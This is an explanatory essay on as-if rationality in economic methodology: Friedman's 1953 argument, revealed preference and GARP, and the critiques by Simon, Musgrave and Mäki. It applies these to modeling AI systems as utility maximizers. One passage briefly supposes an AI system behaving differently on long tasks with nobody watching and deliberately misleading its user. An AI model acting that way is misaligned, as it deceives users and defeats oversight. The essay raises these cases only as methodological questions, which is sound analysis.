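# As-if rationality in economics and what it implies for modeling AI systems as utility maximizers

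## Utility functions and the meaning of "as if"

An as-if claim is a claim that something behaves as it would if it followed a certain procedure, whether or not it does. Economics depends heavily on such claims. Textbook consumers choose as if they maximized a quantity called utility, and textbook firms as if they maximized profit, though hardly any economist thinks that shoppers or managers do the calculations. In the best-known defense of this practice, a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions. Some artificial intelligence researchers have since applied the same model to the systems they build or expect to see built, and they expect an advanced AI system to choose like an ideal agent with consistent beliefs and preferences. Whether the economists' reasons for trusting the model also hold for AI systems depends on what exactly it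 means to choose as if maximizing utility. Explaining that requires some terms from decision theory, the study of how choices fit together with beliefs and desires.

### Preferences, utility and expected utility

A person's preference order ranks options from worst to best, with ties allowed. It is complete if, for any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever the person finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, they also find A at least as good as C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity and is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable at the time but together leave the trader with less money and nothing in return.

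In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman illustrates utility functions with Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, putting better ones on higher lines and options she is indifferent between on the same line. Every option has a place on the page because her preferences are complete, and none needs two places because they are transitive. Any numbering of the lines that increases toward the top is a utility function. The numbers only show where each option sits in her ranking. They are not amounts of pleasure, and Jill does not seek or accumulate them.

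A utility function for gambles has to reflect how far apart the options are, as well as their order. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the money received, in dollars. A sure $40 then has a utility of about 6.3. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5, so this person takes the $40, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. A second person, whose utility is the number of dollars, ranks every sure sum in the same order as the first but takes the gamble, since 50 exceeds 40. How people rank sure sums therefore doesn't determine their attitude to risk.

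The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) recounts how Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had the idea of using lotteries to measure utility. If we set a person's utility at 0 for nothing and 10 for $100, an even chance of the two has an expected utility of 5. If the person finds a certain $25 exactly as good as that gamble, the utility of $25 must also be 5. Other odds give other points on the curve. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

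A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms match some utility function. For a finite set of sure options, completeness and transitivity are enough. For lotteries, von Neumann and Morgenstern added two more axioms. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third does not change which ranks higher. Preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the higher-ranked lottery always has the higher expected utility. In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the options come with known probabilities. From a longer list of axioms, he derived both a utility function and a probability function that represents the person's beliefs. The intuition is that someone who would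 rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely.

Each of these proofs shows that if preferences follow a certain pattern, there is a function that fits it. The proofs don't depend on what causes the choices. The economist Ken Binmore, whose view Lehtinen (2013) discusses at length in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims*, uses the term "causal utility fallacy" for the common mistake of thinking that Adam chose one thing over another because its utility was greater. In fact, the theorist gave it the greater utility because Adam prefers it.

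Savage's probabilities likewise need not be the person's real beliefs, nor the utilities her real desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites Meacham and Weisberg's *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), among others, on this point. Some quite different formula might fit the same preferences and describe her thinking better. A decent reply is that when expected utility fits a person's preferences, the best explanation may well be that she has roughly those beliefs and desires. That inference seems fair for people, since there is plenty of other evidence that they believe and want things. But it goes beyond the theorem, and for an unfamiliar kind of chooser it would need separate support.

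### Revealed preference and its consistency test

The theorems start from preferences, but an observer mostly sees choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from behavior. Someone who takes one option when another was available reveals that the first is at least as good. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. Samuelson wanted to rid the theory of unobservable mental states, and his approach also gave economists a test that real purchases can fail.

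A shopper has 10 to spend each week on two goods. In the first week the goods cost 1 and 2 each, and she spends all 10 on 2 of the first and 4 of the second. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she spends all 10 on 4 of the first and 2 of the second. The second week's bundle would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 in the first week, and the first week's bundle would also have cost 8 in the second. So each week she passed over the other week's bundle, which would have left her with 2 unspent.

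No utility function on which more is better can fit both purchases. In the first week she could have bought the second week's bundle and something extra. If the second week's bundle had been at least as good as the one she chose, that bundle plus the extra would have been better than her choice. The first week's bundle must therefore have the higher utility. But by the same reasoning, the second week's bundle must have the higher utility, and both can't be true. The argument needs the assumption that more is better because a function that assigns the same number to every bundle fits any purchases.

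The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this test to chains of any length. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly so if the other cost less. Purchases satisfy GARP if no chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another that is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Purchases that maximize a strictly increasing utility function always satisfy GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that any finite list of purchases satisfying GARP maximizes some continuous, strictly increasing utility function. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a short proof. An analyst who finds no violation of GARP therefore cannot reject utility maximization from the purchases alone.

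The proof is constructive. Suppose the shopper had bought 4 and 3 in the first week and 3 and 4 in the second. Each bundle costs 10 when she buys it and would have cost 11 in the other week, so neither purchase reveals anything about the other bundle, and GARP holds. Afriat's method then gives a utility function that assigns each bundle the lower of its costs at the two weeks' prices. Both of her bundles score 10, and nothing she could afford in either week scores more. The function fits her purchases, though it is hard to imagine a shopper who thinks like this.

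Real data rarely pass perfectly, so Afriat later proposed measuring the size of a failure in money. In the first example, the contradiction disappears if we cut each week's budget to 80 percent of what she spent, because the rejected bundle cost exactly that much. Her purchases are 80 percent efficient by this measure.

A violation shows that no single fixed ranking lay behind all the purchases, but not why. The shopper may have made a mistake, her tastes may have changed between the weeks, or she may never have had a ranking. Consistency can also become trivially easy to achieve if options are described more finely. Hausman considers Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options, his preferences no longer form a cycle. The axioms don't specify which differences between options count, so someone has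 to decide.

Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether a revealed preference is a preference at all. In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that to prefer x means only that one would choose it, given the opportunity. Hausman objects that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo could still elope with Juliet, but he takes poison because he thinks she is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he would rather die than elope. Moscati (2021) reviews this dispute in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* and sees it as an instance of an old one in the philosophy of science, over whether the unobservable terms of a theory name real things. Francesco Guala's position, one of those Moscati describes, is easy to apply to choosers other than people. Guala holds that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs. On his view,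 psychology produces the disposition in a human being, and something else produces it in a committee, a jellyfish or a robot.

### Three kinds of as-if claim

Economists say "as if" for several reasons, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion. Lehtinen separates an as-if claim, such as "firms behave as if they calculated their marginal costs," from what he calls its attribution, "firms calculate their marginal costs." Making the as-if claim does not commit anyone to the attribution. He also distinguishes accurate assumptions, which describe behavior correctly, from realistic ones, which rest on the true causes of that behavior.

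Some as-if claims mean that an error is negligible. A stone falls as if it were in a vacuum because the air hardly affects it. Whether such a claim is true depends on how close the real conditions are to the ideal ones, and for a feather it is false. Lehtinen includes in this category a looser use, which he finds in Alan Kirman's remark that individuals are adaptive and only behave "as if" they optimize. An economist who talks this way may accept that the description of individuals is wrong, but use it because the result for the market does not depend on such details. Showing that people fail to optimize is then relevant only if their failure changes that result.

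Other as-if claims ascribe thoughts to something that does not have them, to describe its behavior accurately. One example is Friedman's expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the physics. Lehtinen's own example is a model of strategic voting, in which people abandon a favorite who cannot win. Each simulated voter receives a noisy numerical signal about the other voters' preferences, converts it into probabilities and computes expected utilities. Real voters do not make these calculations, but Lehtinen thinks they do weigh how much they like each candidate against the candidate's chance of winning, so the model still represents the causes of their votes correctly. A critic would have to show that voters do not weigh these things, since both sides already agree that voters cannot do the mathematics.

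The remaining kind of "as if" is non-committal about the mind. Binmore writes that Eve chooses as though she were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, and he would write it even if she were consciously pursuing as much satisfaction as she could get. He asserts only that her choices meet the consistency conditions. She could deliberate in terms of expected utility and still violate those conditions through bad arithmetic, or she could meet them without any such deliberation. Daniel Dennett's way of treating a thermostat as if it wanted to keep the room at one temperature is non-committal in the same sense.

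### The ideal agent in AI

The ideal-agent model came into AI as a design goal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, for decades the field's standard textbook, defines a rational agent as one that picks the action it expects to do best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) wrote that AI researchers are trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. Parkes and Wellman called this synthetic agent *machina economicus*.

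Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists typically observe behavior and try to recover the objective behind it, whereas engineers using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, take the objective as given and look for the behavior that scores highest. The reward those engineers wrote down can't simply be read as the AI's utility function, because it describes how the system was trained and doesn't settle what the finished system tends to choose.

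Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, distinguish literal, metaphorical and normative readings of claims about what an AI system prefers. On the literal reading, training has reinforced certain aims, and the system acts on them. This is no longer an as-if claim, because it says the system actually has these aims. Consistent choices alone cannot establish that without evidence about what produces them.

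On the metaphorical reading, a utility function is a compact summary of stable behavior, as in the revealed preference tradition. This applies Binmore's non-committal claim about Eve to an AI system. Tests like GARP directly check whether choices fit such a summary, and researchers have begun to run them on language models. But a summary of past choices doesn't by itself give a reason to expect the next choice to fit.

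The normative reading treats utility maximization as a standard of good choice. A system that falls short has made a mistake, but this does not show that the standard is wrong, just as errors in addition do not show that arithmetic is wrong. So the standard alone cannot be used to predict what a system will do. Hausman points out that the theory of rational choice becomes a theory of actual choice only with the added hypothesis that people are approximately rational. Anyone who uses the ideal-agent model to predict what AI systems will do needs a similar hypothesis about them, and some reason to believe it.

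## Friedman's argument that predictions, not assumptions, test a theory

In the 1940s, economists argued in the *American Economic Review* over whether businessmen make decisions the way textbooks assume. In the textbook account, a firm maximizes profit by expanding output until marginal revenue, the extra income from selling one more unit, equals marginal cost, the extra cost of making it. Until then, each additional unit adds to profit. In 1946 Richard Lester, drawing partly on surveys of businessmen, objected that managers don't decide this way. He thought it would be impractical for the manager of a plant with many processes even to attempt the calculation. Fritz Machlup replied the same year with a long defense of marginal analysis and a detailed criticism of questionnaires.

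Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, thought that most of this exchange missed the point. To him, the main issue was whether firms behave as marginal analysis implies, and it hardly mattered whether managers consult cost schedules. He granted that Lester had some evidence of the right kind. Lester had cited the response of employment to American minimum-wage laws and to the Papen plan, a German hiring scheme of 1932, as cases that marginal analysis gets wrong. But Friedman found that only one other contributor, George Stigler, even mentioned this evidence. He also complained that Machlup, who was broadly on his side, came close to presenting the theory as a tautology, which would be true whatever firms did and so couldn't predict anything.

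### The argument

Friedman starts from the claim that positive economics, the study of what is rather than what ought to be, exists to make predictions. Predictions can be about the past, so if a hypothesis implies that something happened in 1906 and records show that it did, the prediction has succeeded. Each theory is meant to explain a particular class of phenomena, and only predictions about that class test it. The theory of the firm is meant to explain prices and quantities in markets, so a manager's answers to a questionnaire don't test it.

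He then argues that no theory's assumptions are true in every detail. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the color of the traders' eyes and the chemistry of the soil. Friedman admits that this is partly a straw man, since critics only want more realistic assumptions. But they still have to say which departures from reality matter. Everyone would agree that a theory of business can ignore the color of businessmen's eyes but not their costs, because costs make more difference to what businesses do. According to Friedman, we can find that out only by checking whether predictions improve when we take costs into account.

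Friedman concluded that an assumption has to be close enough to the truth for the purpose, and that we can judge this only by testing the theory's predictions. On this view, testing a theory's assumptions and testing its predictions are the same test. He also made a bolder claim, which critics have quoted ever since: "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions." He meant that an important theory explains much with little, so it leaves most things out. In a footnote he added that unrealistic assumptions don't guarantee a significant theory.

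The bolder claim conflates leaving out a fact with denying it. Melitz (1965) distinguishes the two in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*. An economist who says that each additional worker adds less to output has ignored the order in which goods are produced, but has not assumed that there is no order. Mäki (2009), in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, likewise distinguishes failing to tell the whole truth, which no theory can avoid, from saying something false. The wheat market example shows only that theories are incomplete, so it doesn't answer Lester's complaint that a particular statement about managers was false. Friedman's better answer is that a false statement may be close enough, and he defends it with a series of examples.

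### The ball, the leaves, the billiard player and the firm

In a vacuum, a dropped object falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. From a roof 100 feet up, the fall should take √(2 × 100 ÷ 32) = 2.5 seconds. The air around the building has a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, but a compact ball still lands very close to the calculated time. The formula also gives 2.5 seconds for a feather, which is far too short. Friedman says that whether 15 is close enough to zero is a foolish question by itself. The same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot, or 0.0075 tons per square inch, and none of these numbers is large or small until we know what we are dropping and how accurate an answer we need.

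The formula does worse for a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air there is thinner and so closer to the vacuum the formula assumes. It predicts that the ball will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds, reach 800 feet per second by that point, and keep speeding up until it lands. A real ball stops gaining speed well before it lands. So even if we know how far an assumption is from the truth, we can't judge from that alone how large the error in the prediction will be.

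Friedman concludes that the vacuum assumption is false for a feather because the formula doesn't work, not the other way around. That seems too strong because, as he acknowledges, physicists have a more general theory that includes some of the effects of air, and they can use it to estimate the formula's error for a light object before anyone drops one. Economists often lack such a theory, so they mostly have to find a formula's limits by trial.

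Friedman's next example is the leaves on a tree, which don't think at all. He suggests that they are arranged as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. This hypothesis predicts that leaves will be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side, and this is roughly what we see. He says it doesn't matter that leaves know no physics, because the hypothesis is only about how dense they are. The assumption of maximizing is also practical because it replaces an endless list of rules for trees in open fields, trees on northern slopes and so on.

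In this case we know why the hypothesis works. Sunlight helps leaves grow, so there are more of them where there is more sun. Friedman also prefers this explanation, but only because it belongs to a more general theory that has passed more tests, not because it is more realistic. Yet the two accounts differ even in the leaf density they predict. If someone builds a wall that shades the south side, leaves that could move would rearrange themselves at once, but someone who knows the mechanism can foresee that real foliage will take much longer to adjust.

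The expert billiard player, an example Friedman and Leonard Savage had used in 1948, shoots as if he knew the physics. He does have a mind, but he doesn't use it as the model describes. Asked how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. Friedman trusts the model because someone who couldn't get essentially the same results in some way would not be an expert. This confidence depends on having picked an expert, so it wouldn't carry over to a beginner.

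Friedman says it is only a short step from the billiard player to the firm, which behaves as if it knew its costs and the demand for its products and calculated the most profitable course. He considers a businessman's claim to set prices by average cost about as helpful as the player's claim that he "just figures it out." Competition supports the hypothesis for firms, as expertise did for the player, because firms that stray far from maximum profit tend to lose resources. Friedman gave even more weight to the hypothesis's record, since economists had applied it countless times and its implications had repeatedly gone uncontradicted. But he conceded that this record was extremely hard to document, and he pointed instead to the hypothesis's long use and the lack of a widely accepted rival. This is thin evidence for an argument that rests entirely on predictive success. Picchio, in *When the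 "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, cites the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, who replied that people worry about the assumptions of economics because they are dissatisfied with its predictions.

Mäki argues that the assumption that firms pursue profit plays a different role from the assumption that a ball falls in a vacuum. The vacuum assumption sets air resistance aside to isolate the effect of gravity. The profit assumption describes the force at work, so its counterpart in physics is gravity. The counterpart of the vacuum would be an assumption that other motives, such as fairness or reputation, have no influence. The claim about gravity remains true when there is some air around the ball, but the theory's central claim would be false if managers did not pursue profit at all. Friedman can reply that his claim was about the outcomes firms reach, not their motives. That position is consistent,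 but it makes the theory depend heavily on competition to produce those outcomes.

### Where a theory works, and for what purpose

Friedman thought that even a successful formula works only in certain circumstances. He called those circumstances, and the size of the formula's errors in different circumstances, "an essential part of the hypothesis," and the part most likely to need revision as experience accumulates. For example, the claim that bodies fall as if in a vacuum is not a usable hypothesis until someone specifies which bodies it covers and how far they fall.

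Friedman's own example is the American cigarette industry. To predict how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices, he would treat the manufacturers as perfect competitors, which sell an identical product and have no influence over its price. The same model would have failed to predict how they behaved in the Second World War, when the government capped prices while costs rose. Perfect competitors would have produced less, but the manufacturers mostly kept to the legal prices and produced substantially more, presumably because each wanted to protect its market share and its brand. He says that economists would doubtless have recognized beforehand that the model did not suit this problem. Perhaps they would, but only because they knew about brands and rivalry, which the model leaves out. He accepts that applying a model always takes some judgment, which economists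 learn by experience.

An assumption that works for one purpose may also fail for another. Friedman illustrates this with basing-point pricing, in which the sellers of a product such as steel all calculate freight from the same agreed location, wherever their plants are, so a buyer gets the same quote from each of them. If we assume that businessmen seek maximum returns by any means, including monopoly power, we can predict that this pricing will tend to appear where there are few producers, freight is expensive, demand shifts from place to place and the law forbids open price agreements. If we generally find it under those conditions, the assumption is acceptable for predicting markets.

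Now suppose a prosecutor wants to know which firms to charge under the Sherman Act, the American law against conspiracies in restraint of trade. The relevant hypothesis is then that firms deliberately set up the system to collude. Letters and memorandums would be evidence for this, and a good record of predicting where the system appears does not show that such documents exist. Friedman allows that success in the first task should make us somewhat more confident about the second. The increase in confidence depends on how closely related the two tasks are, and he offers no formula for calculating it.

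Anyone who defends the ideal-agent model of AI in Friedman's way also has to say which behavior the model is meant to predict, and under what conditions. If a language model's choices between gambles fit a utility function, the ideal-agent model has succeeded for one purpose. That may be some reason to expect the same function to predict what the system does on a long task with nobody watching, but it is a weak reason unless the two situations are closely related. Some questions about AI systems, like the prosecutor's, are about how the behavior came about. One example is whether a system misled its user deliberately, which a model that only predicts behavior was not built to answer.

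### Nagel, Samuelson and Simon

The American Economic Association held a session on Friedman's methodology at its 1962 meetings, and the *American Economic Review* published the papers the next year. The critics included the philosopher Ernest Nagel and the economists Paul Samuelson and Herbert Simon. Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007) reprints Simon's short contribution, which also summarizes one of Nagel's points.

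Nagel observed that whether a statement is an assumption or a conclusion depends on how someone chooses to set out the theory, which makes a rule that lets us test only the conclusions look arbitrary. Friedman had made much the same point, but he held that a theory's purpose decides which of its statements count as implications, and that what we call assumptions are generally about things the theory isn't meant to explain. This answer keeps the distinction but weakens the rule, because it means that Lester's surveys do test real consequences of the theory of the firm, although not the ones Friedman cares about. Hausman sees no good reason to disregard those consequences, and compares someone who does to a used-car buyer who takes a test drive but refuses to look under the hood.

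Friedman conceded that the accuracy of a theory's assumptions can provide indirect evidence for it, and that the weight of this evidence depends on how closely the phenomena the assumptions describe are related to those the theory is meant to explain. Picchio reports that Friedman added the part of the essay containing this concession in a later draft, and that the historian J. Daniel Hammond attributes the change to criticism from Arthur Burns and Stigler. Melitz notes that the concession comes after the main arguments, which Friedman states categorically, and that it has little effect on how he treats actual tests of assumptions.

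Samuelson nicknamed Friedman's position the "F-twist." In *Milton Friedman's Stance*, Hoover (2004) quotes Samuelson's description of it as the view that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences are accurate enough to be useful, and that the realism of its assumptions is "quite irrelevant to its validity and worth." Hoover takes the initial as a sign that Samuelson knew he might be misreading Friedman.

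The blog series *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) goes through Samuelson's reasoning. Let A be a compact set of assumptions, B the theory they yield, and C the full set of the theory's consequences. Each implies the other two, so they are all true or all false, and a false assumption in A means there is a false consequence in C. If we have confirmed only some of the consequences, they support only the part of the theory that is equivalent to them. By this reasoning, an economist who finds that firms respond to taxes as predicted, but that managers don't calculate marginal costs, should keep the claim about taxes and give up the claim about managers.

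In some ways Friedman had already done this when he restated the law of falling bodies without mentioning a vacuum, as the claim that the formula gives the distance fallen in a wide range of circumstances. Stanley Wong gave a more serious reply to Samuelson in 1973. He argued that a theory logically equivalent to its observable consequences can't explain them, because it only restates them. Cutting a theory down to its confirmed consequences also removes what we most want from it, guidance about cases that nobody has checked. Wong did not side with Friedman, however, because he thought that concentrating on prediction neglected explanation just as badly.

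Simon's objection is the most damaging because he accepts that predictions matter and questions whether anyone has checked them. He divides the theory into three statements. X is that businessmen want to maximize profits, Y is that they can and do make the necessary calculations, and Z is that market prices and quantities are at the levels that maximize firms' profits. Friedman holds that X and Y may be false as long as Z is true. Simon replies that nobody has observed Z, and he can't imagine how anyone could, since an outside tester is no better able than the firm to find the maximum. The argument that only profit maximizers survive doesn't help, because we can't identify the profit maximizers either. There is plenty of evidence about Y, and most of it shows that Y is false. Simon wanted economists to find out how businessmen actually make decisions and to build a theory of markets on that.

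The best reply is that economists can test the theory without observing the maximum itself, by checking what it implies about changes, such as whether a new tax raises the price and reduces sales. Friedman used the theory this way for cigarettes. But such tests are easy to pass. A firm that adds a fixed percentage to its average cost will also raise its price when a tax raises its costs, and it will probably sell less. Such correct predictions support the maximizing hypothesis only where rival accounts predict something different.

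Simon also proposed replacing Friedman's view of unrealistic assumptions with what he called the principle of continuity of approximation, which holds that if real conditions are sufficiently close to the assumptions of an idealized theory, its conclusions will be approximately correct. Galileo could assume a vacuum because real conditions sometimes come close enough to one. On this view, lack of realism is never a merit, and scientists accept it only because they can't calculate everything. Friedman's example of a ball dropped from an airplane shows how hard it is to judge what is sufficiently close. The thinner air at 30,000 feet was closer to a vacuum, but still not close enough for so long a fall. Simon thought the statistics of his day were little help in deciding such cases, because a significance test assesses whether a deviation from the theory is likely to be due to chance, not whether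 it is too large to tolerate.

### Whether Friedman was an instrumentalist

Instrumentalists regard theories as tools for prediction and do not ask whether they are true, while realists think that science should also discover what really causes things. Picchio traces the instrumentalist reading of Friedman back to Nagel's 1963 commentary, and much in the essay supports it. Friedman calls prediction the ultimate goal of a positive science, and he often puts the word "explain" in quotation marks. He also notes that any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses. For example, if a tax on a product raises its price by exactly the amount of the tax, the cause may be competition with constant costs or a monopoly facing a suitable demand curve. Picchio suggests that Friedman set explanation aside for this reason. For choosing among theories that fit equally well, Friedman offers only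 simplicity and fruitfulness, and he admits that neither has a fully objective definition.

Hausman also reads Friedman as an instrumentalist, though an unusual one. A standard instrumentalist would care whether all of a theory's observable implications are correct, including those about what managers say in surveys, while Friedman cares only whether the theory predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain.

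Mäki calls the essay an "F-Mix" because he finds no single doctrine in it. In some places Friedman treats the realism of assumptions as irrelevant. In others he treats unrealism as a virtue, which can't be right as a general rule, because it would favor the even less realistic assumption that firms try to maximize their losses. Elsewhere he asks whether assumptions are close enough to the truth. Like Lehtinen, Mäki finds more than one meaning in "as if," since gravity really acts on the ball but the leaves have no intentions. He prefers to drop the leaves example and rewrite the essay as a realist one, in which false assumptions help to isolate a real cause. He doesn't claim that Friedman meant this, and Friedman made a policy of not responding to commentaries on the essay. Hoyningen-Huene thinks that asking whether the essay is instrumentalist or realist is the wrong question, and that it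 makes more sense in light of Max Weber's "ideal types," deliberately simplified concepts to which real cases only roughly correspond.

Hoover concludes from how Friedman worked that he was a realist about causes. In 1963 Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who argued that changes in the quantity of money have a large influence on business cycles, imagined that the production of dressmakers' pins followed the cycle as closely as money does. They said they still wouldn't believe in a pin theory of the business cycle, because pins are a trifling part of the economy and nobody can think of a way for them to move the rest of it. They doubted the theory's assumptions even while supposing that its predictions were excellent.

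Picchio finds the same thing in Friedman's presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968. In it, Friedman attacked the Phillips curve, a statistical relation between inflation and unemployment, for its assumptions about people's expectations, even though its predictions seemed to be holding up at the time. Picchio argues that Friedman would have had no reason to object if he had followed his own rule.

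## Musgrave's three kinds of unrealistic assumption

Friedman and his early critics argued about whether a theory's assumptions have to be true. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that economists make assumptions for at least three reasons, often using the same words. A reader of "assume that the government has a balanced budget" can't tell from the sentence alone what the economist is claiming, and so can't judge whether it is true.

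### One sentence, three claims

Suppose an economist's theory predicts inflation from the growth of the money supply. She assumes a balanced budget, meaning that the government spends exactly what it collects. A critic calls this assumption false because hardly any government does so. *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) describes the three things Musgrave thought such an assumption could mean, none of which the critic's remark refutes.

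The economist may mean that deficits and surpluses have no detectable effect on inflation. This is a negligibility assumption, and a country with a huge deficit can be evidence for it. She can test it by comparing the theory's errors in countries with large deficits to its errors in countries with nearly balanced budgets. If the errors are much larger where deficits are large, the assumption is probably false.

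Or she may mean that the theory applies only if the budget is balanced. With this domain assumption, she concedes that deficits may matter and limits what the theory covers. Her claim is true if the theory's predictions hold where budgets balance, so only evidence from those countries can test it. Anyone applying the theory to a particular country also has to check that its budget is balanced.

She may also mean "let us suppose, for the moment, that the budget is balanced." This is a heuristic assumption. She knows that deficits affect inflation and plans to include them once she has worked out the simpler case. Since she isn't yet claiming anything about actual economies, no fact about inflation could make the assumption true. We can still judge whether it was a good place to start by whether she manages to replace it and whether the theory then predicts better.

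### The retreat from one kind to another

Musgrave conjectured that criticism can push an assumption from one kind to the next. Suppose the economist has figures for forty countries, four of which have nearly balanced budgets. While she treats deficits as negligible, a bad prediction for any of the forty counts against her theory. When the theory fails in countries with large deficits, she replies that she meant it only for balanced budgets. She can now test it on only four countries, and it is no use to a government that runs a deficit. Critics complain that a theory of four countries is not much use, and she answers that assuming a balanced budget was only a first step toward a fuller theory. Results from the forty countries can then no longer refute the theory, because she no longer claims that it describes any of them.

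The sentence about the budget stayed the same throughout. Musgrave expected economists to miss such changes unless they distinguished the three kinds of assumption. If they missed them, people might keep trusting the theory as much as they did when it covered forty countries.

Giving up a refuted claim is not wrong in itself. Caamaño Alegre describes how Newton at first neglected the planets' pull on one another as too small to matter. When astronomers' observations became more precise, this approximation was no longer good enough, and a theory of perturbations was developed to calculate how far the neglected forces move each planet from its simple orbit. Newton's negligibility assumption became a heuristic one, but the promised correction was made, and the corrected theory had to agree with more precise observations than before.

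### What is left of Friedman's dictum

Musgrave held that Friedman's dictum, that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions, is false for all three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption claims only that some factor has little effect, so one that works is true, not unrealistic. Nurmi, in *The F-Twist and the Evaluation of Political Institutions*, notes that Musgrave gave Friedman credit for insisting that we can evaluate such an assumption only by testing the whole theory. But if the theory passes, we have learned that the factor is negligible, which is no reason to think that a theory gains anything from being false.

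For domain assumptions, the reverse of the dictum is true. The more rarely a condition holds, the fewer cases in which anyone can test or use the theory. A theory that applied only to governments with exactly balanced budgets would have very little significance because its assumption is so unrealistic.

Heuristic assumptions are harder for Musgrave because everyone knows they are false. Nurmi complains that Musgrave states his conclusion about them without a clear argument. *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth* (Mäki, 2000) likewise accepts Musgrave's refutation for every kind but this one. The status of Friedman's main hypothesis, that firms behave as if they maximized their returns, is also disputed. Lehtinen quotes Musgrave's complaint that the logic of "as if" statements is "terribly unclear." Nurmi disagrees with Musgrave and reads the hypothesis as a heuristic assumption: if firms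 were trying to maximize, they would do what we observe them doing. On this reading, a false assumption accounts for a wide range of behavior, as we would expect from the dictum.

Nurmi also defends the dictum with an idea from the philosophers Władysław Krajewski and Leszek Nowak. They describe a series of laws, the first of which holds only if several disturbing factors are all zero. Each later law drops one of these false conditions and allows for that factor, until no false conditions remain. Nurmi's example begins with choice among certain outcomes, then adds risk, uncertainty and finally other people who are also choosing. Every version requires preferences to be complete and transitive. So the most idealized theory contains the core of all the others, and in this sense the least realistic theory is the most significant.

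This gives Friedman less support than he wanted. The early theory matters because its core survives when theorists remove the false conditions, but they can't know this until they have removed them.

### Mäki on purposes and promises

In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki also distinguishes an effect too small to detect from one too small to matter, and explains that whether an effect matters depends on the purpose and the audience. He considers the assumption that an economy has no foreign trade. If central bankers want to forecast inflation to a given accuracy, this assumption is more likely to be acceptable for the United States than for Finland, which depends more on trade. It is also more likely to be acceptable if they can tolerate a rougher forecast. A claim that an effect is negligible is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what the model is for.

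Mäki replaces domain assumptions with what he calls applicability assumptions. A model applies where the neglected factor is absent or has a negligible effect. If it applied only where the factor was absent, a theory that assumes a balanced budget would cover only the few governments whose budgets balance exactly.

He renames heuristic assumptions "early-step assumptions," which modelers make at one stage and relax at a later one. Many textbooks, for example, begin with an economy closed to trade and open it in later chapters, where readers can confirm that the assumption has been relaxed. But if modelers haven't yet taken the later step, there may be only an intention or a promise to do so, and a promise isn't true or false in the way a claim about trade is.

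Even when modelers keep the promise, that is a fact about what they do. Mäki compares it with the facts that an assumption makes economics easier to teach, or that a certain journal won't accept a paper without it. Such facts can explain why economists make an assumption without removing the worry that it is false. Claims of negligibility and applicability can remove that worry because their truth depends partly on how the economy works.

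### Hindriks on what economists cannot observe

Economists make some false assumptions because nobody can solve the problem without them. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls these tractability assumptions. His main case is the method that Robert Solow published in 1957 for measuring productivity growth, the part of output growth that doesn't come from using more labor or capital. Solow's method subtracts the growth of each input, weighted by its share of costs, from the growth of output. Labor's cost share is the wage bill divided by the product of output and marginal cost, but no business or statistical agency reports marginal cost. Solow assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, so he could divide the wage bill by sales revenue instead. He also assumed constant returns to scale, which makes the shares of labor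 and capital add up to 1, so he needed data on only one of them.

Suppose that in a good year an industry's output grows by 5 percent, its labor by 4 percent and its capital by 1 percent, and that wages are 60 percent of revenue. Solow's formula puts productivity growth at 5 − (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) = 2.2 percent. But if the price is 25 percent above marginal cost, labor's cost share is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the correct figure is 5 − (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1) = 1.75 percent. In a slump, when labor shrinks faster than capital, the formula understates productivity growth instead. The false assumption that price equals marginal cost makes productivity appear to follow the business cycle more closely than it does.

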